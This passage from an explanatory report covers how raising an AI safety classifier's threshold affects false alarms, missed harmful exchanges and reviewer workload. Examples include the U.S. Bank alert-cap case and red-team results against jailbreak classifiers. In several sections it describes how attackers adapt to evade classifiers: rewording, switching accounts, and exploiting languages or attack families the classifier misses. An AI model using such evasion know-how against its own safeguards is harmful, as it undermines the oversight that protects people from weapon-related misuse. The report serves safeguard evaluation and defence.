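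Stored examples are much worse for measuring a tiny false-alarm rate. If the true rate at a threshold of 0.80 is 0.02%, a set of 10,000 harmless exchanges would produce two false alarms on average, but could easily produce none or four by chance. A larger set would reduce this variation, but the estimate would be reliable only if the exchanges resembled real traffic.

### Whether a threshold carries over to real traffic

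A threshold set on curated test prompts can flag far more harmless prompts from real users than the developer intended. *Beyond AUROC* used 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions, to set thresholds for five detectors on each of four open models. Each threshold was meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. On prompts from WildChat, which real users wrote, 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations flagged more than 5%. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from ToxicChat, another set of real-user prompts, depending on the model.

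Sampling error with only 200 prompts would explain a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, but most of the combinations had higher rates. MTK also produced fewer false alarms when its threshold came from an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts, so the kind of prompt mattered as well as the number.

Setting the threshold on real-user prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to about 5%, but the detector then missed many more attacks. On the Llama-2 model, MTK's average catch rate over twelve families of jailbreaks fell from 96.5% to 57%. The earlier figure was high partly because the detector was flagging far more prompts of every kind.

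An error of this size could ruin the invented company's plan. If the company had measured its 0.02% rate on curated prompts and the true rate were 5.4 times higher, as in MTK's worst case, a threshold of 0.80 would produce about 10,885 triggers a day, more than the company gets now. The multiplier comes from a different detector with a much looser target, so this example illustrates the risk but isn't a forecast.

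Some thresholds carry over to new data. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) studies a guard that decides whether an agent's action goes ahead or waits for a human's answer. A threshold chosen on separate validation data performed about as well on unfamiliar test material as on familiar material, though it let the agent act alone slightly more often than the threshold in the main results. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that looks for omissions in medical summaries. When thresholds set on one dataset were applied to another, the error stayed within a 15% limit in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other.

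CARE's thresholds stayed within the limit largely because they started well inside it. They required extra checking because a threshold made for one dataset did not balance errors against workload efficiently on another. A developer who can't measure the new traffic can also leave a wide margin, but a company that is raising its threshold to save work is trying to remove that margin.

### Shadow running

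The company can avoid most of this uncertainty by measuring the false-alarm rate on its own traffic in a shadow run, in which the old setting stays in force while the system records what the new one would have done. Cunningham and colleagues used a shadow run for their cascade.

The shadow run shows about 2,085 triggers a day at 0.80. Reviewers have already judged all of them, because any exchange that scores above 0.80 also scores above 0.50. They confirmed 85 as harmful and dismissed about 2,000, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.02%. The company should continue the shadow run for at least a full week, because Sunday traffic may be quite different from Tuesday traffic.

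Logged scores can be too low when the classifier checks an answer as the model writes it. If the safeguard cuts an answer off as soon as its score passes 0.50, the log may show a top score of 0.55, even though the finished answer would have reached 0.95. Counting the logged scores above a new threshold of 0.80 would then underestimate the new trigger rate. To get a fair count, the company has to let the model finish a sample of these answers without showing them to the user, then score the complete versions.

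To estimate the effect of lowering a threshold, the company needs scores for exchanges that never triggered the safeguard, and many systems don't keep those. Nobody has reviewed the additional exchanges that the lower threshold would catch either, so the company has to pay people to label a sample.

Even a careful shadow run does not capture how people will react to the new threshold. When the classifier blocks a question, the person asking may rephrase it several times or give up, so traffic under the new threshold will differ somewhat from traffic under the old one.

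### Splitting the results by group

An overall catch rate of 85% could hide a much lower rate for some users. Suppose that 80 of the 100 daily harmful exchanges are in English and 20 are in other languages:

| | Harmful exchanges a day | Missed at 0.50 | Missed at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80 | 3 | 8 |
| Other languages | 20 | 2 | 7 |
| All | 100 | 5 | 15 |

Each group has five more misses a day, but the catch rate falls from about 96% to 90% in English and from 90% to 65% in other languages. An attacker who speaks a second language could take advantage of this difference.

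The company should make the same comparison for each product and user group, but it will soon run short of examples. If 400 of its 2,000 test exchanges are split evenly among ten other languages, each language has 40. A measured catch rate of 65% would then have a margin of error of about 15 points, so the company would need more examples to tell which languages have a problem.

The estimate needs a separate catch rate for each attack technique, because a small change in the threshold can remove nearly all protection against one of them. In *Beyond AUROC*, MTK caught 11.4% of one family of attacks on Llama-2 at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and the whole family at a threshold that flagged 7.6%. The family's scores were so close together that this small change moved the threshold past most of them. A fall in the overall catch rate from 95% to 85% could therefore mean that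 the classifier catches slightly less of everything, or that it has stopped catching a technique that makes up a tenth of the test set. The second is much more dangerous, because attackers can switch to the technique that the classifier misses.

False-alarm rates also vary between groups. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security detector for language models, includes a simple way to measure this. The evaluators first choose one threshold for all their data. They then find the threshold that would have given the same false-alarm rate on each source of data alone, and report how widely these thresholds spread around the shared one. If the invented company's homework product needed a threshold of 0.74 to reach a false-alarm rate of 0.02% and its coding product needed 0.91, a shared threshold of 0.80 would interrupt programmers more than planned and block less in the homework product than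 the 0.02% rate allows.

### How many reviewers the company needs

If each review takes five minutes, the company needs about 105 reviewers at the old threshold. It would need about 22 for the 2,085 daily triggers at 0.80, so the change seems to free more than 80 people.

The saving is probably smaller than that, because the remaining reviews will be harder. At 0.50, about one trigger in 106 is a real case, and at 0.80 about one in 25 is. Suppose a false alarm takes four and a half minutes and a real case takes an hour, because the reviewer has to read the account's history and write a report. The average review then takes five minutes at the old threshold but nearly seven at the new one, so the company needs about 30 reviewers. If it had already cut its team to 22, it would quickly build up a backlog of the cases it most wanted to review.

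These are averages, and queues depend on busy days too. The company also needs spare capacity for appeals, training and checking what the new threshold misses.

Users, like reviewers, will tolerate only so many false alarms. *Gate AI* aims for a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, because operators report that above roughly that level, users start to ignore the detector or find ways around it. At that rate, a service with ten million exchanges a day would have about 100,000 false alarms daily, so the acceptable rate depends heavily on traffic volume and who deals with the alarms.

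### Why the usual dashboard shows only an improvement

The company can now put its estimates side by side:

| Per day | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | 10,095 | 2,085 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | about 10,000 | about 2,000 |
| Triggers that are correct | 1 in 106 | 1 in 25 |
| Reviewers needed, at five minutes each | about 105 | about 22 |
| Harmful exchanges caught | 95 | 85 |
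| Harmful exchanges missed | 5 | 15 |

Triggers fall by 79%, while misses triple. Over a year, the classifier would miss about 5,475 harmful exchanges instead of 1,825.

Teams running a classifier usually watch triggers, complaints and the length of the review queue, and all three improve when the threshold is raised. If one in a hundred wrongly blocked users complains, a drop from 10,000 such users a day to 2,000 reduces complaints from 100 a day to 20. Precision also rises, so the classifier appears more accurate even though only the threshold has changed.

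The misses generate no such signal, because someone who gets the help they wanted with a weapon won't complain. Confirmed cases fall from 95 to 85 a day, but a daily count of that size varies by about ten by chance. Over a month the fall would be clear, from about 2,850 cases to 2,550, but a manager could easily attribute it to fewer attempted attacks. To see how many more harmful exchanges the new threshold misses, the company has to look among the exchanges that no longer trigger anything.

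### Sampling just below the threshold

The additional misses all score between the old threshold and the new one. About 8,010 exchanges a day fall in this band, of which 10 are harmful. While the threshold is still 0.50, reviewers look at every exchange in the band, so the company can count the harmful ones from its review records, provided the reviewers have been judging triggers carefully.

This evidence stops on the day the threshold changes, because nobody reviews the band after that. The number of harmful exchanges in it might then grow as attackers learn what gets through. The company can check for this by reviewing a sample of exchanges that score just below the new threshold. Banks call this below-threshold testing and use it to adjust the systems that detect money laundering.

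The difficulty is that harmful exchanges make up only 1 in 801 of the band. If the company takes a random sample of n exchanges from a month of logs, the chance that it contains no harmful ones is:

(1 − 10/8,010)ⁿ

With a sample of 500, the company would have about a 54% chance of finding no harmful exchanges, even though the band contains 10 every day. It would need a sample of about 2,400 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

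Finding no harmful exchanges in a sample of 500 statistically rules out only a harmful share above about 0.6%. That share of the band would be about 48 harmful exchanges a day, so the sample gives little indication of whether the true daily number is 0, 10 or 40.

Reviewing 2,400 exchanges takes about 200 hours, or 25 reviewer-days. The company hopes to save around 80 reviewer-days every day, so it could repeat this check each month and still keep almost all of the saving.

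It can also find more cases with the same effort by sampling more heavily from the top of the band, where the harmful share should be higher. Suppose 801 of the 8,010 exchanges score between 0.70 and 0.80, and these include 6 of the 10 harmful ones. If reviewers take 400 of their 500 exchanges from this slice and 100 from the rest of the band, the chance of finding no harmful exchanges falls from 54% to about 5%.

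The company then has to correct for the uneven sampling when it estimates the total. Each harmful exchange that reviewers find among the 400 represents about 2 a day, but each one among the 100 represents about 72, so a single find there would change the estimate a lot. Weighted sampling works well for showing that a problem exists, but a precise count needs a larger sample from the lower scores.

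Weighting by score also depends on the classifier giving harmful material high scores. If the classifier gives low scores to attacks written as stories, few of them will reach the sample. The company could choose some of the sample at random and some with a separate detector that makes different mistakes.

Sampling is of little use for finding the 5 harmful exchanges that score below 0.50. They are among almost ten million others, so reviewers would have to read about two million exchanges to find one. The company has to rely on labelled tests and red-teaming for those.

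### What U.S. Bank did with its below-threshold tests

One large American bank ran this kind of test for years, got alarming results and then stopped testing. The fullest account is in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Bancorp* (2018), an agreement to defer prosecution in which the bank's parent company accepted a detailed statement of facts. There are further figures in *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that receives banks' reports of suspicious activity.

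From 2004, U.S. Bank monitored transactions with a program called SearchSpace. One of its tools, the Security Blanket, scored each transaction monthly on how unusual it was for that customer. The other tools, called Queries, were rules for detecting particular signs of suspicious activity. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set the Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, instead of an alert for every transaction above a score that indicated a certain level of risk.

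The bank then cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as it grew. It capped the six of its 22 Queries that produced the most alerts. The bank acknowledged in internal documents from as early as 2005 that the limits were "increasingly based on staffing levels". For much of the period, it had only 25 to 30 investigators. One report on wire transfers in June 2013 listed more than 57,000 customers with alerts (possibly including duplicates), and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

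From at least 2007, the bank's staff also sampled and investigated items just below the limits on several Queries. In December 2009, the head of anti-money-laundering work told the chief compliance officer that 17 of 47 such items had led to a suspicious activity report. (He gave this as 26% in his memo, but it is 36%.) He warned that a regulator could easily argue that the bank should be investigating more alerts. By November 2011, the yearly average share of sampled items that led to a report ranged from 30% to 80% across the four tested Queries, and FinCEN puts the overall average at 50%.

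The bank's rates were so high that even 47 items were plenty. In the invented company's band, a random sample of 47 exchanges would contain nothing harmful about 94% of the time, so an AI developer is likely to get much less clear evidence from a similar test than the bank did.

Staff on the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank did not have enough investigators for the extra alerts. In April 2012 it stopped the testing. The reason recorded in the committee's minutes was that most of the customers found this way would eventually rise above the threshold and get reviewed anyway. The employee who came up with this explanation admitted that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half had done so. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the bank stopped mainly because the tests kept finding reportable activity that it lacked the resources to address.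 The employee who wrote the minutes left this out, partly because he knew the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), could ask to see them.

A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived in 2012 and ordered an end to the limits on the Security Blanket. In February 2013 the bank replaced them with fixed score thresholds chosen to reproduce the old limit of 500. The number of alerts stayed between 380 and 610 a month, and the thresholds were in effect still a staffing limit. An assessor should therefore ask how the developer chose a new threshold. The invented company's move to 0.80 also started with a long review queue, and the company can defend it only if it has measured what it loses by making the change.

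The bank had no independent check that might have exposed the problem. The OCC had recommended independent validation of SearchSpace since 2008, but the employee who managed the system wrote the validations himself and asked a colleague to sign them, assuring the colleague that he was "not making any representation" that he was validating anything. The chief compliance officer removed mentions of the alert caps from a presentation for the chief executive.

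The arrangement ended in 2014, after a new OCC examiner began asking questions. That year a consultant sampled 68 accounts that had fallen below the limits and found that 26 (38%) showed unusual activity with no reasonable explanation. The bank later re-examined several six-month periods with better monitoring. This produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering more than $700 million in transactions. FinCEN attributed 1,528 of the reports to suppressed alerts. The others involved money transfers that the bank had not monitored and customers whose risk it had not properly assessed.

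Only about one in eleven of those additional alerts led to a report, a far smaller share than in the bank's own tests. The re-examination covered more kinds of activity than those tests and probably reached further below the old limits. Rates found just below a threshold may therefore overstate the rates further down, and a developer should not apply them to everything the safeguard does not flag.

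In February 2018 the parent company agreed to pay $528 million, including a $75 million penalty from the OCC, to settle the criminal case. FinCEN imposed a $185 million penalty, of which $70 million was on top of the other payments, and the Federal Reserve added $15 million. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018), puts the total at $613 million. The share attributable to the alert caps can't be determined, because the case also covered the unmonitored transfers, inaccurate currency reports and the bank's failure to report a customer who ran an illegal lending business. By the time of the settlement, the bank had spent more than $200 million on improvements and employed 228 people in anti-money-laundering roles that included investigating alerts.

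### New York's rule on monitoring thresholds

New York had meanwhile written rules for this kind of system. Part 504 of its financial regulations applies to banks, cheque cashers and money transmitters that the state licenses. As published by Justia, the rule requires them to set thresholds designed to detect suspicious activity, document the thresholds and the assumptions behind them, and keep analysing whether both are still relevant. They have to test the monitoring program before and after it goes into service. They also need policies to ensure that changes are "defined, managed, controlled, reported, and audited", and enough money and qualified staff to run the program.

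The first draft of the New York Department of Financial Services' *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* went further than the final text. It banned any change made because an institution lacked the resources to review its alerts, or made to avoid filing reports. Skadden's *NYDFS Finalizes Rule to Regulate Transaction Monitoring, Filtering* (2016) lists the removal of this ban among the main differences in the final rule. The final text instead requires institutions to document any part of the program that needs material improvement and what they are doing about it.

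A bank in New York may therefore raise a threshold when its investigators are overloaded, and the rule lets the bank set its own policy on who can approve this. But the bank must still fund and staff the program properly. Each year its board or a senior officer must certify to the state that the program complies. An executive would find it hard to sign that certification if the bank had chosen its thresholds only to fit its headcount. The bank must also keep the supporting records for five years. *Part 504 Compliance Deadline Fast Approaching for BFSI Firms in New York* (2026), by the consultancy Perficient, still describes the certification as a significant annual requirement.

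An AI developer could copy most of this without a law. The ban that New York dropped would probably be too strict for AI classifiers as well, since reviewers tired by too many false alarms also miss real cases. Requiring the developer to document the shortage and measure what the higher threshold misses would address the more serious problem at U.S. Bank, where staff knew that real cases were being missed and the bank stopped counting them.

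### What a score of 0.80 means

In the invented company's traffic, only about 4% of exchanges that score above 0.80 are harmful, and about 0.1% of those that score between 0.50 and 0.80 are. Someone choosing a threshold would therefore be wrong to read a score of 0.80 as an 80% probability of harm.

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. An ECE of 0 means that confidence matches accuracy in every group, and an ECE of 0.20 means that they differ by 20 percentage points on average.

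*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as content moderators, reports widely varying expected calibration error (ECE), from 0.127 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama flagged too much, so its error was only 0.030 on harmful items but 0.730 on harmless ones. OLMo flagged too little and showed the reverse pattern. It also had the highest miss rate of the ranked models despite having the lowest ECE, so a developer who picked a moderator by ECE alone could choose the one that misses the most harmful content.

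Accurate classifiers can still be poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduces a guard model called LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average error of the models compared, at 0.0875. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest at separating safe from unsafe text, but their confidence was less reliable. Qwen3Guard also made substantially more mistakes with over 90% confidence than LLaDA-Guard did. Such mistakes are a particular problem for threshold changes, because a harmful exchange that the classifier confidently classifies as safe will be missed at almost any threshold and won't appear in a sample taken just below it.

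Guard models also give different scores to paraphrases of the same content, and smaller models are less consistent (*Guarding the Meaning*, 2025). An exchange that scores 0.82 in one phrasing might score 0.76 in another, so a person blocked at a threshold of 0.80 might get through just by rewording the request.

A threshold can be useful even when the scores are poorly calibrated. If the company has measured that a threshold of 0.80 catches 85% of harmful exchanges and flags 0.02% of harmless ones, it can rely on those rates even if a score of 0.80 doesn't correspond to an 80% probability of harm. But it has to measure the rates, and the measurements go out of date.

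Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested what happens when a developer replaces the guarded model but keeps the old probe and threshold. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then measured the false-alarm rate again on an updated version of the model. They made 18 comparisons across 16 updates of public models. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons, which were mostly between a raw model and its chat version. It did so in two of the other nine, which were mostly between successive chat models or later training stages, and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, never changed by more than 0.0058.

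The most worrying result came when the researchers moved from version 0.1 of Mistral-7B-Instruct to version 0.2. The false-alarm rate dropped to about one-eighteenth of its old level, the only large fall they found, but the catch rate also dropped, from 73.8% to 36.5%. A team watching triggers and complaints would probably have seen the update as an improvement.

Shire and Kim also tested a quick check that needs no new labels. The developer reruns the harmless prompts used to set the threshold through the updated model. From the average and spread of their scores, the developer estimates how many harmless prompts will now cross the threshold, and the check raises an alarm if that estimate has doubled or halved. In the first group of updates, measured at many layers of each model, the check caught about 92% of the harmful shifts, compared with about 2% for a rule based on AUROC, and correctly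 raised no alarm for about 90% of the other shifts.

The developer can correct the threshold using the same stored prompts. When Shire and Kim recalculated it from the new scores, the false-alarm rate returned almost exactly to 1% in the first nine comparisons. This works only if the stored prompts still resemble what users write. The catch rate may still differ from the old one, so the developer has to measure it again with labelled harmful prompts.

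Changes in traffic are harder to detect than a model update. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when they are confident enough to meet a precision target. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, precision at the old setting fell to 75.3%. Adjusting exactly for the new mix restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered fewer than half of all requests. Shifts in which the requests look the same but the right answers change are harder still to detect. After 2,000 checks, monitoring had detected a 2.5% shift of this kind only 11.3% of the time. A company that re-measures its threshold once a year could easily spend most of the year relying on rates that no longer hold.

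## Testing the new threshold against people trying to get past it

The invented company estimates that a threshold of 0.80 would catch 85% of harmful exchanges, but it based that estimate on exchanges people wrote while the threshold was 0.50. Once attackers notice that more gets through, they will write differently, so the company also needs a red team that tries to get past the new threshold and adapts to it.

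### What re-scoring old attacks leaves out

People who want a harmful answer usually try more than once. Suppose a red-team member's three successive drafts scored 0.95, 0.70 and 0.45. At a threshold of 0.50, the classifier caught the first two and missed the third. At 0.80, it would have caught only the first.

In a live attack at 0.80, the tester would have stopped at the second draft, after one trigger instead of two, and reused its wording for the next question. Re-scoring shows that one more draft gets through, but not that the attack now takes less time, carries less risk of suspension and may produce more answers afterwards.

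Those answers may also be better, because getting around a classifier tends to make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. A higher threshold might let attackers use methods that reduce accuracy less, though Cunningham and colleagues didn't test this.

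Any stored attack that got past the old threshold of 0.50 also gets past the new one of 0.80, because a score below 0.50 is also below 0.80. If a red team needed 100 days to get past the old threshold, an equally skilled team should not need longer to get past the new one, apart from luck.

Several recent papers found that defences look much stronger against a fixed list of attacks than against attackers who adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences that stopped most fixed prompt injections, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that an agent reads to take control of it, let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. These tests used 40 cases chosen as vulnerable, so the rate across all cases may be lower. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), an adaptive jailbreak succeeded 98% of the time against an undefended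 agent and 97.9% against one protected by Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences, and recommends using human attackers as well as automated ones.

These results are for whole defences, so the company can't use them to work out how much weaker a threshold of 0.80 is than one of 0.50. But they suggest that 85% is closer to a best case than to a prediction.

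### How a lower catch rate adds up

Suppose the company makes up for the higher threshold by suspending accounts at the third trigger instead of the fifth. If attempts are independent and the classifier catches each one with probability c, an attacker gets nothing only when it catches the first three in a row:

chance of at least one success before suspension = 1 − c³

At a catch rate of 90%, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. At 60%, it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The table also includes the company's own two catch rates and gives the average number of attempts that get through before the suspension, which is 3 × (1 − c) / c, where c is the catch rate.

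| Catch rate | Chance of at least one success | Average successes before suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (threshold 0.50) | 14% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 27% | 0.33 |
| 85% (threshold 0.80) | 39% | 0.53 |
| 60% | 78% | 2.0 |

When the catch rate falls from 90% to 60%, each attempt becomes four times as likely to succeed, but the average number of successes rises sixfold because the attacker also gets more attempts before the third trigger, five on average instead of just over three.

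New accounts make this worse. An attacker who can use three accounts in turn has a 37% chance of at least one success at a catch rate of 95%, and a 77% chance at 85%.

Real attempts aren't independent, which can raise or lower the chance of a success before suspension. For example, attackers learn from being caught. If the catch rate drops from 90% on the first attempt to 80% on the second and 70% on the third, that chance is about 50%, compared with 27% if the catch rate stayed at 90%.

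Attackers also differ from one another. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of attempts because nine attackers in ten are clumsy and always get caught, while the tenth has a wording that always works. Only 10% of attackers get an answer, but they never trigger the classifier, so the company never suspends them and they can ask as many questions as they like. In this case, the formula overstates how many attackers succeed and badly understates how many answers the successful ones get.

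An attempt that the classifier misses can still fail because the model itself refuses. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which evaluates the MTK detector, combines the two defences like this:

evasion success rate = attack success rate × (1 − catch rate)

If half of all attacks would succeed against the model without the classifier, the evasion success rate is 2.5% at a threshold of 0.50 and 7.5% at 0.80. The model's refusals lower the rate at both thresholds, but raising the threshold still triples it. These figures multiply the share of attacks the classifier misses by the share that would succeed against the model, which is valid only if the classifier catches those attacks as often as it catches the rest. A red team can avoid this assumption by counting the attacks that get past both the classifier and the model.

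### Anthropic's tests of four classifier systems

The most detailed public results of this kind come from Cunningham and colleagues, who had people attack four successive designs. Participants in a bounty programme tried to get answers to eight questions about CBRN weapons, for a top reward of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. A language model graded each answer against a list of key points. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's answer, and an attack that worked on more than five of the eight questions was classed as a high-risk vulnerability.

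The first design used separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. The researchers replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the input, then put a less compute-intensive classifier in front of it. In the last design, the probe that screens traffic also contributes to the final score.

| System | Strictness | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
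|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Refused 0.1% of WildChat | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | Refused 0.1% of WildChat | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | Second stage alone flagged 0.1% of WildChat | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 |
| Final system | Flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a shadow run | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 |

Four of the 13 attacks on the oldest system worked on all eight questions, and participants reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each one. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. They found none on the last two systems, although the final system faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts.

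Human red-teamers tested each system at only one setting. The researchers also varied the score at which the probe passes an exchange to the second classifier, but only on stored attacks and to study how much computation the system used. The robustness figures therefore apply only to the settings the red-teamers tested. If Anthropic raised the final system's threshold until it flagged 0.03% of traffic, the paper's results couldn't be used to predict how many vulnerabilities a new round of red-teaming would find.

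The counts are also too small to rank the systems with much confidence. If the oldest and the final system were equally easy to break per query, a result at least this favourable to the final system would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The same calculation comparing the exchange classifier with the oldest system gives about 25%. Both calculations treat queries as independent, but one person may send thousands of variations on a single idea, so the real uncertainty is greater.

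Even the number of queries counted depends on the threshold. The researchers counted only queries from participants whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out people who were using the programme for something else. A looser classifier refuses less, so some attackers would drop out of the count and the vulnerability rate would look higher. A developer comparing two thresholds should choose whose queries to count by a different rule, such as whether the participant submitted an attack.

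The campaigns differed in other ways too. For the last two systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes made the programme more efficient, but they make it harder to tell how much of the difference in results comes from the classifiers.

The bounty programme also missed some attacks. It found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, but according to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the programme found some, using substantial effort and automated tools.

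Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% flag rate as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries flagged. The two rates are probably close, since harmful queries are rare, but a shadow run can measure only the paper's version without anyone labelling the traffic.

The researchers also found that bugs in the surrounding software can act as jailbreaks, however good the classifier is. The invented company's red team should therefore attack a complete copy of the product. Sending test prompts straight to the classifier would not reveal, for example, an override table that still gives one product a different threshold.

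### What a test with no successful attacks can rule out

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts with one type of attack and the classifier catches them all. The true miss rate is probably not zero. If it were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

This is just under 5%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 1%. In general, the bound after n attempts with no misses is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts.

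The 300 attempts have to be substantially different from one another. If testers made 30 small variations on each of ten attacks, and the variations nearly always succeeded or failed together, the test would provide little more information than ten attempts would. Catching all ten would rule out only miss rates above about 26%.

The bound also applies only to attacks like those tested, so a 1% miss rate on one type may not hold for a type that nobody tried. The invented company couldn't show a miss rate that low for harmful exchanges in general, because its classifier misses 15% of them at a threshold of 0.80. It could show one for a narrower claim, such as that the classifier still catches a jailbreak that circulated widely last year.

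In Anthropic's tests, participants attacked the final system for 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If finding one took 579 hours on average, the chance of that result would be 5%. So the test rules out, with 95% confidence, an average below about 579 hours, or roughly 14 working weeks for one person. This assumes that all participants were equally likely to find a universal jailbreak in an hour of work.

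A few hours of testing by the right expert may be more informative than hundreds by a mixed group. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests AI models and their safeguards. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, its staff found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Two of those tests used requests about biological misuse on leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known flaw to break the earlier model, while the later one took over seven hours and a new attack. These hours aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because the systems and the definitions of success differ.

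Hours of human effort may become a less useful measure as attacks are automated. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic's participants had already sent about 114 queries per recorded hour of effort, so many of them were presumably using software. Developers that report hours should also report how many queries the testers sent and what tools they had.

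### The UK AI Security Institute's principles

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, gives developers a five-step process:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, ideally including which attackers they have to stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful output, some keep dangerous people from using the system at all, and some maintain the others over time.
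3. Document evidence that they work, such as red-teaming, tests on stored data and automated attacks. Third parties should gather this evidence or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessment after deployment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. UK AISI also sees value in showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing it with sensitive details removed.

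The process lets a developer judge a threshold change against a requirement it has already written. Suppose the requirement is that a novice should need at least 90 days of evasion to get the 60 answers in the earlier example. A threshold of 0.80 passes if the test result is 95 days and fails if it is 40. Without a requirement, the developer would have to decide after seeing the result whether 40 days was enough, and it would be tempted to accept that result because it wants a shorter review queue.

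UK AISI recommends reassessment because safeguards that were strong enough at release can become too weak, for example when new jailbreaks appear. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds that the number of people trying to get past safeguards will grow. A developer can also weaken its own safeguards. A company that red-teams every three months and raises its threshold the day after a test could run the new setting for nearly three months before red-teaming it. Its plan should therefore call for tests after certain changes as well as on set dates.

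Continuous testing would shorten the gap. Clymer and colleagues prefer it to periodic testing because a developer that tests only periodically has to guess how robustness changes between tests. A standing bounty programme can provide continuous testing if its participants attack the live product, because they then start testing a new threshold as soon as it goes into service. The company needs to record which threshold was in force for each submission. Otherwise it will mix results from the 0.50 and 0.80 thresholds and underestimate how far robustness has fallen.

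OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes an example of such repeated testing. UK AISI began attacking the company's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. The teams met roughly weekly. UK AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. This work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the vulnerabilities were in the product's configuration and let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation.

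OpenAI switched off account bans for these tests so that UK AISI's staff could keep working. Towards the end of testing, they could still find universal attacks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many moderation flags. OpenAI reports that UK AISI thought a real attacker would probably have been flagged and eventually banned while developing such an attack.

That reasoning depends on the thresholds, because a higher threshold produces fewer flags during the same search. A developer who relies on this kind of argument has to count the flags again at the new setting, even if the finished attack works as before.

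Clymer and colleagues include this count in the main exercise by letting testers keep their accounts and telling them each time they would have lost one.

### A full exercise or a short one

A full red-team exercise takes hundreds or thousands of hours. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns for its biological safeguards. No company can repeat a full exercise for every small change, so a developer will often want a few testers to spend a week on the new threshold instead.

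A short exercise is good at finding serious problems. The testers can start with stored attacks that scored between 0.50 and 0.80, improve them, and see how many full answers they can get. If someone finds a universal jailbreak in the first afternoon, the company can keep the old threshold without further testing.

A short exercise that finds nothing is much less informative. If five testers work 40 hours each, 200 hours in total, and find no universal jailbreak, the company can rule out only an average discovery time below about 67 hours. That would be poor evidence for an assessment that relies on an average of 100 days.

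Comparing two thresholds is harder still. Suppose a high-risk vulnerability takes an average of 200 hours to find at a threshold of 0.50 and 80 hours at 0.80. If the company spends 200 hours attacking each, it should expect to find one vulnerability at the old threshold and 2.5 at the new one. But the counts vary by chance, and about 30% of the time the testers would find no more at 0.80 than at 0.50. The company would then see no sign that the new threshold is two and a half times as easy to break. With 1,700 hours on each, this would happen only about 1% of the time.

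The company can learn more from a short exercise by measuring partial success. Each tester might get answers to two of the eight questions at 0.50 and four at 0.80 without reaching a high-risk vulnerability, and that difference would show up in a few days. It helps to assign testers to the two thresholds at random and to keep the questions, rewards and grading the same. If the company compares new testers at 0.80 with last year's testers at 0.50, it can't separate the effect of the threshold from differences in skill.

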